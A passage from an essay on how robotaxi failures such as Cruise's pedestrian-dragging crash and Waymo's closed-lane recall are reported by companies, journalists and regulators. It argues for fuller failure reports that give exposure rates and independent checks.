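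The accounts of Cruise's motives also changed. Quinn Emanuel, working for Cruise and General Motors, reported that the evidence so far did not establish an intention to mislead regulators, none of whom it had interviewed. SiliconANGLE put that finding in its headline, *No intentional deception found in Cruise's handling of October accident* (2024), while Fortune (2024) quoted the same report's criticism of a "passive, nontransparent approach". Ten months later, Cruise accepted responsibility for a charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. Someone who had read only the SiliconANGLE headline would have had the wrong idea.

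Still, Cruise deserves some credit for publishing a report that quoted its own employees' most embarrassing messages. Prosecutors counted the publication in its favour.

### What headlines leave out

Many news stories report incidents without giving a rate. Curry (2026), in *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*, reports how many times the cars entered construction zones and how many vehicles were recalled, but not how many closures the cars encountered. If Waymo doesn't publish that figure, a reporter can't supply it but can tell readers it is missing.

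Short summaries of past failures also tend to get the cause wrong. The Waymo cars that stalled in the San Francisco blackout were waiting for remote assistants, but Curry writes that they didn't know how to drive without working traffic signals. Waymo's school-bus recall was about a wrong prediction, not the failure to recognise school buses that Curry describes. A reader who believes Curry would expect better detection to fix both problems.

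Companies tend to publish rates without describing individual incidents. Waymo's crash-rate comparison, for example, leaves out incidents in which its vehicles entered closed lanes. A fair press release would include both.

Blaming a human can also hide a machine's part in a failure. The headline about Waymo's illegal school-bus pass in Austin attributed it to human error and omitted that the software had followed the bad advice. When Cruise released the Quinn Emanuel report, it emphasised the hit-and-run driver's role and claimed that the taxi "unavoidably" struck the woman, although its engineering consultants had concluded only that the collision might have been unavoidable. The hit-and-run driver was mostly to blame for the first impact, but not for the taxi dragging the woman.

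News reports also exaggerate survey findings. YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars* found Britons the most wary, with 73% uneasy about driverless cars. Jervis (2026), in *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars*, described this unease as hatred and generalized from eight countries to the whole world.

Slotkin (2026), in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, argues that people hold machines to too strict a standard because they overrate their own driving, and that this delays cars that could save tens of thousands of lives a year. He has a point about the average trip, although robotaxis haven't yet driven far enough for anyone to measure their effect on deaths precisely. But a single robotaxi failure deserves more attention than a single human one because the whole fleet runs the same software.

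### Publish everything, or keep some of it confidential?

The main reason to publish failure reports is that outsiders can find mistakes in them. Koopman used Cruise's reports to argue that the taxi could have avoided the pedestrian, contrary to the consultants' conclusion. Other developers can also use the reports to test their own cars for the same weakness, for instance by checking what a car does when someone is trapped underneath.

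Companies argue that detailed reports give away trade secrets. That is a good reason to withhold source code or a model's design, but not to withhold that a car entered a closed lane at night or whether it was within its operating limits, because a competitor could learn little from either.

A stronger argument for confidentiality is that employees may stop writing down their worries if they expect them to be published, and investigators would then lose evidence. US aviation has a reasonable compromise. The law bars the NTSB from releasing cockpit voice recordings, but the agency publishes transcripts of the relevant parts along with the facts of the accident. A robotaxi company could similarly publish a timeline of what the car detected and did, while sharing engineers' discussions only with investigators.

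Injured people also have a claim to privacy. Cruise staff said the company's chief executive wanted to avoid showing the pedestrian's "traumatic" injuries, which is a decent reason for cutting a video. But Cruise could have told reporters about the dragging in one sentence without showing her.

Agencies also withhold records. According to MuckRock's *Cruise incident*, the California DMV refused a request to release any of its videos and reports on the crash because the law exempts investigation files that an agency compiles for licensing. The exemption makes sense during an investigation, but withholding everything is much harder to defend once the investigation has ended.

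Openness can also put a company at a disadvantage. In a 2025 experiment with 1,276 US adults, people rated doctors as less competent and less trustworthy if an advertisement mentioned that they used AI, even though no failure was involved, according to Open Minds' *Public Has Negative Perceptions Of AI Use In Health Care Settings*. A hospital that also volunteers its failures could lose patients to one that doesn't, even if the first hospital's software is safer. The best answer is to require every company and hospital to publish both its failures and its exposure, meaning the number of chances to fail. NHTSA's order required Cruise to report its mileage by zip code every 90 days, so regular exposure reports are practical, though that order didn't require publication.

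In the Texas poll, 80% to 83% of respondents wanted companies to report all collisions to the government. But outsiders also need access to those reports, which the regulator may keep confidential.

### What a fair report contains

A fair report should describe the failure, its worst consequence, the conditions in which it happened, and how often the system had operated in those conditions without failing. It should explain what the software got wrong and what the people involved did. It should also cover any earlier repairs, the evidence that the new one works, what is still unknown, and who has checked the account.

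Waymo's comment on its June 2026 recall for closed freeway lanes, as Curry quotes it, is a typical company announcement. It says that Waymo "voluntarily restricted freeway operations", "proactively notified" regulators and decided on a "voluntary software recall". Here is how it compares with the wider public record:

| Element | Waymo's comment | Wider public record |
|---|---|---|
| Failure and consequence | Missing | 13 entries into closed lanes, no collisions or injuries |
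| Conditions | Missing | Ramp closure signs in Phoenix, cones in the Bay Area |
| Chances to fail | Missing | Missing |
| What the software got wrong | Missing | Partly explained, with the cause field blank |
| Earlier repairs | The May restriction only | Also the April restriction, after which seven more cars entered closed lanes |
| New repair | "Making improvements" | A description of the changes |
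| Independent check | Regulators notified | No published verification |

In its comment to a reporter, Waymo praised its own response but did not describe the failure. It would be unfair to expect every detail in a short comment, and Waymo's recall report to NHTSA contains much more. Calling the recall "voluntary" is also only partly accurate, because a manufacturer that decides its vehicles have a safety defect must file a recall.

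Waymo could have given the public a much better account in a few sentences:

> Our cars drove into closed freeway lanes 13 times on three days in April and May. Nobody was hurt, but road crews could have been. We restricted freeway driving after the first six incidents, but seven more followed. We are now installing new software. We don't yet know how well it works on the road, so each month we will publish how many closures our cars encounter and how many they enter.
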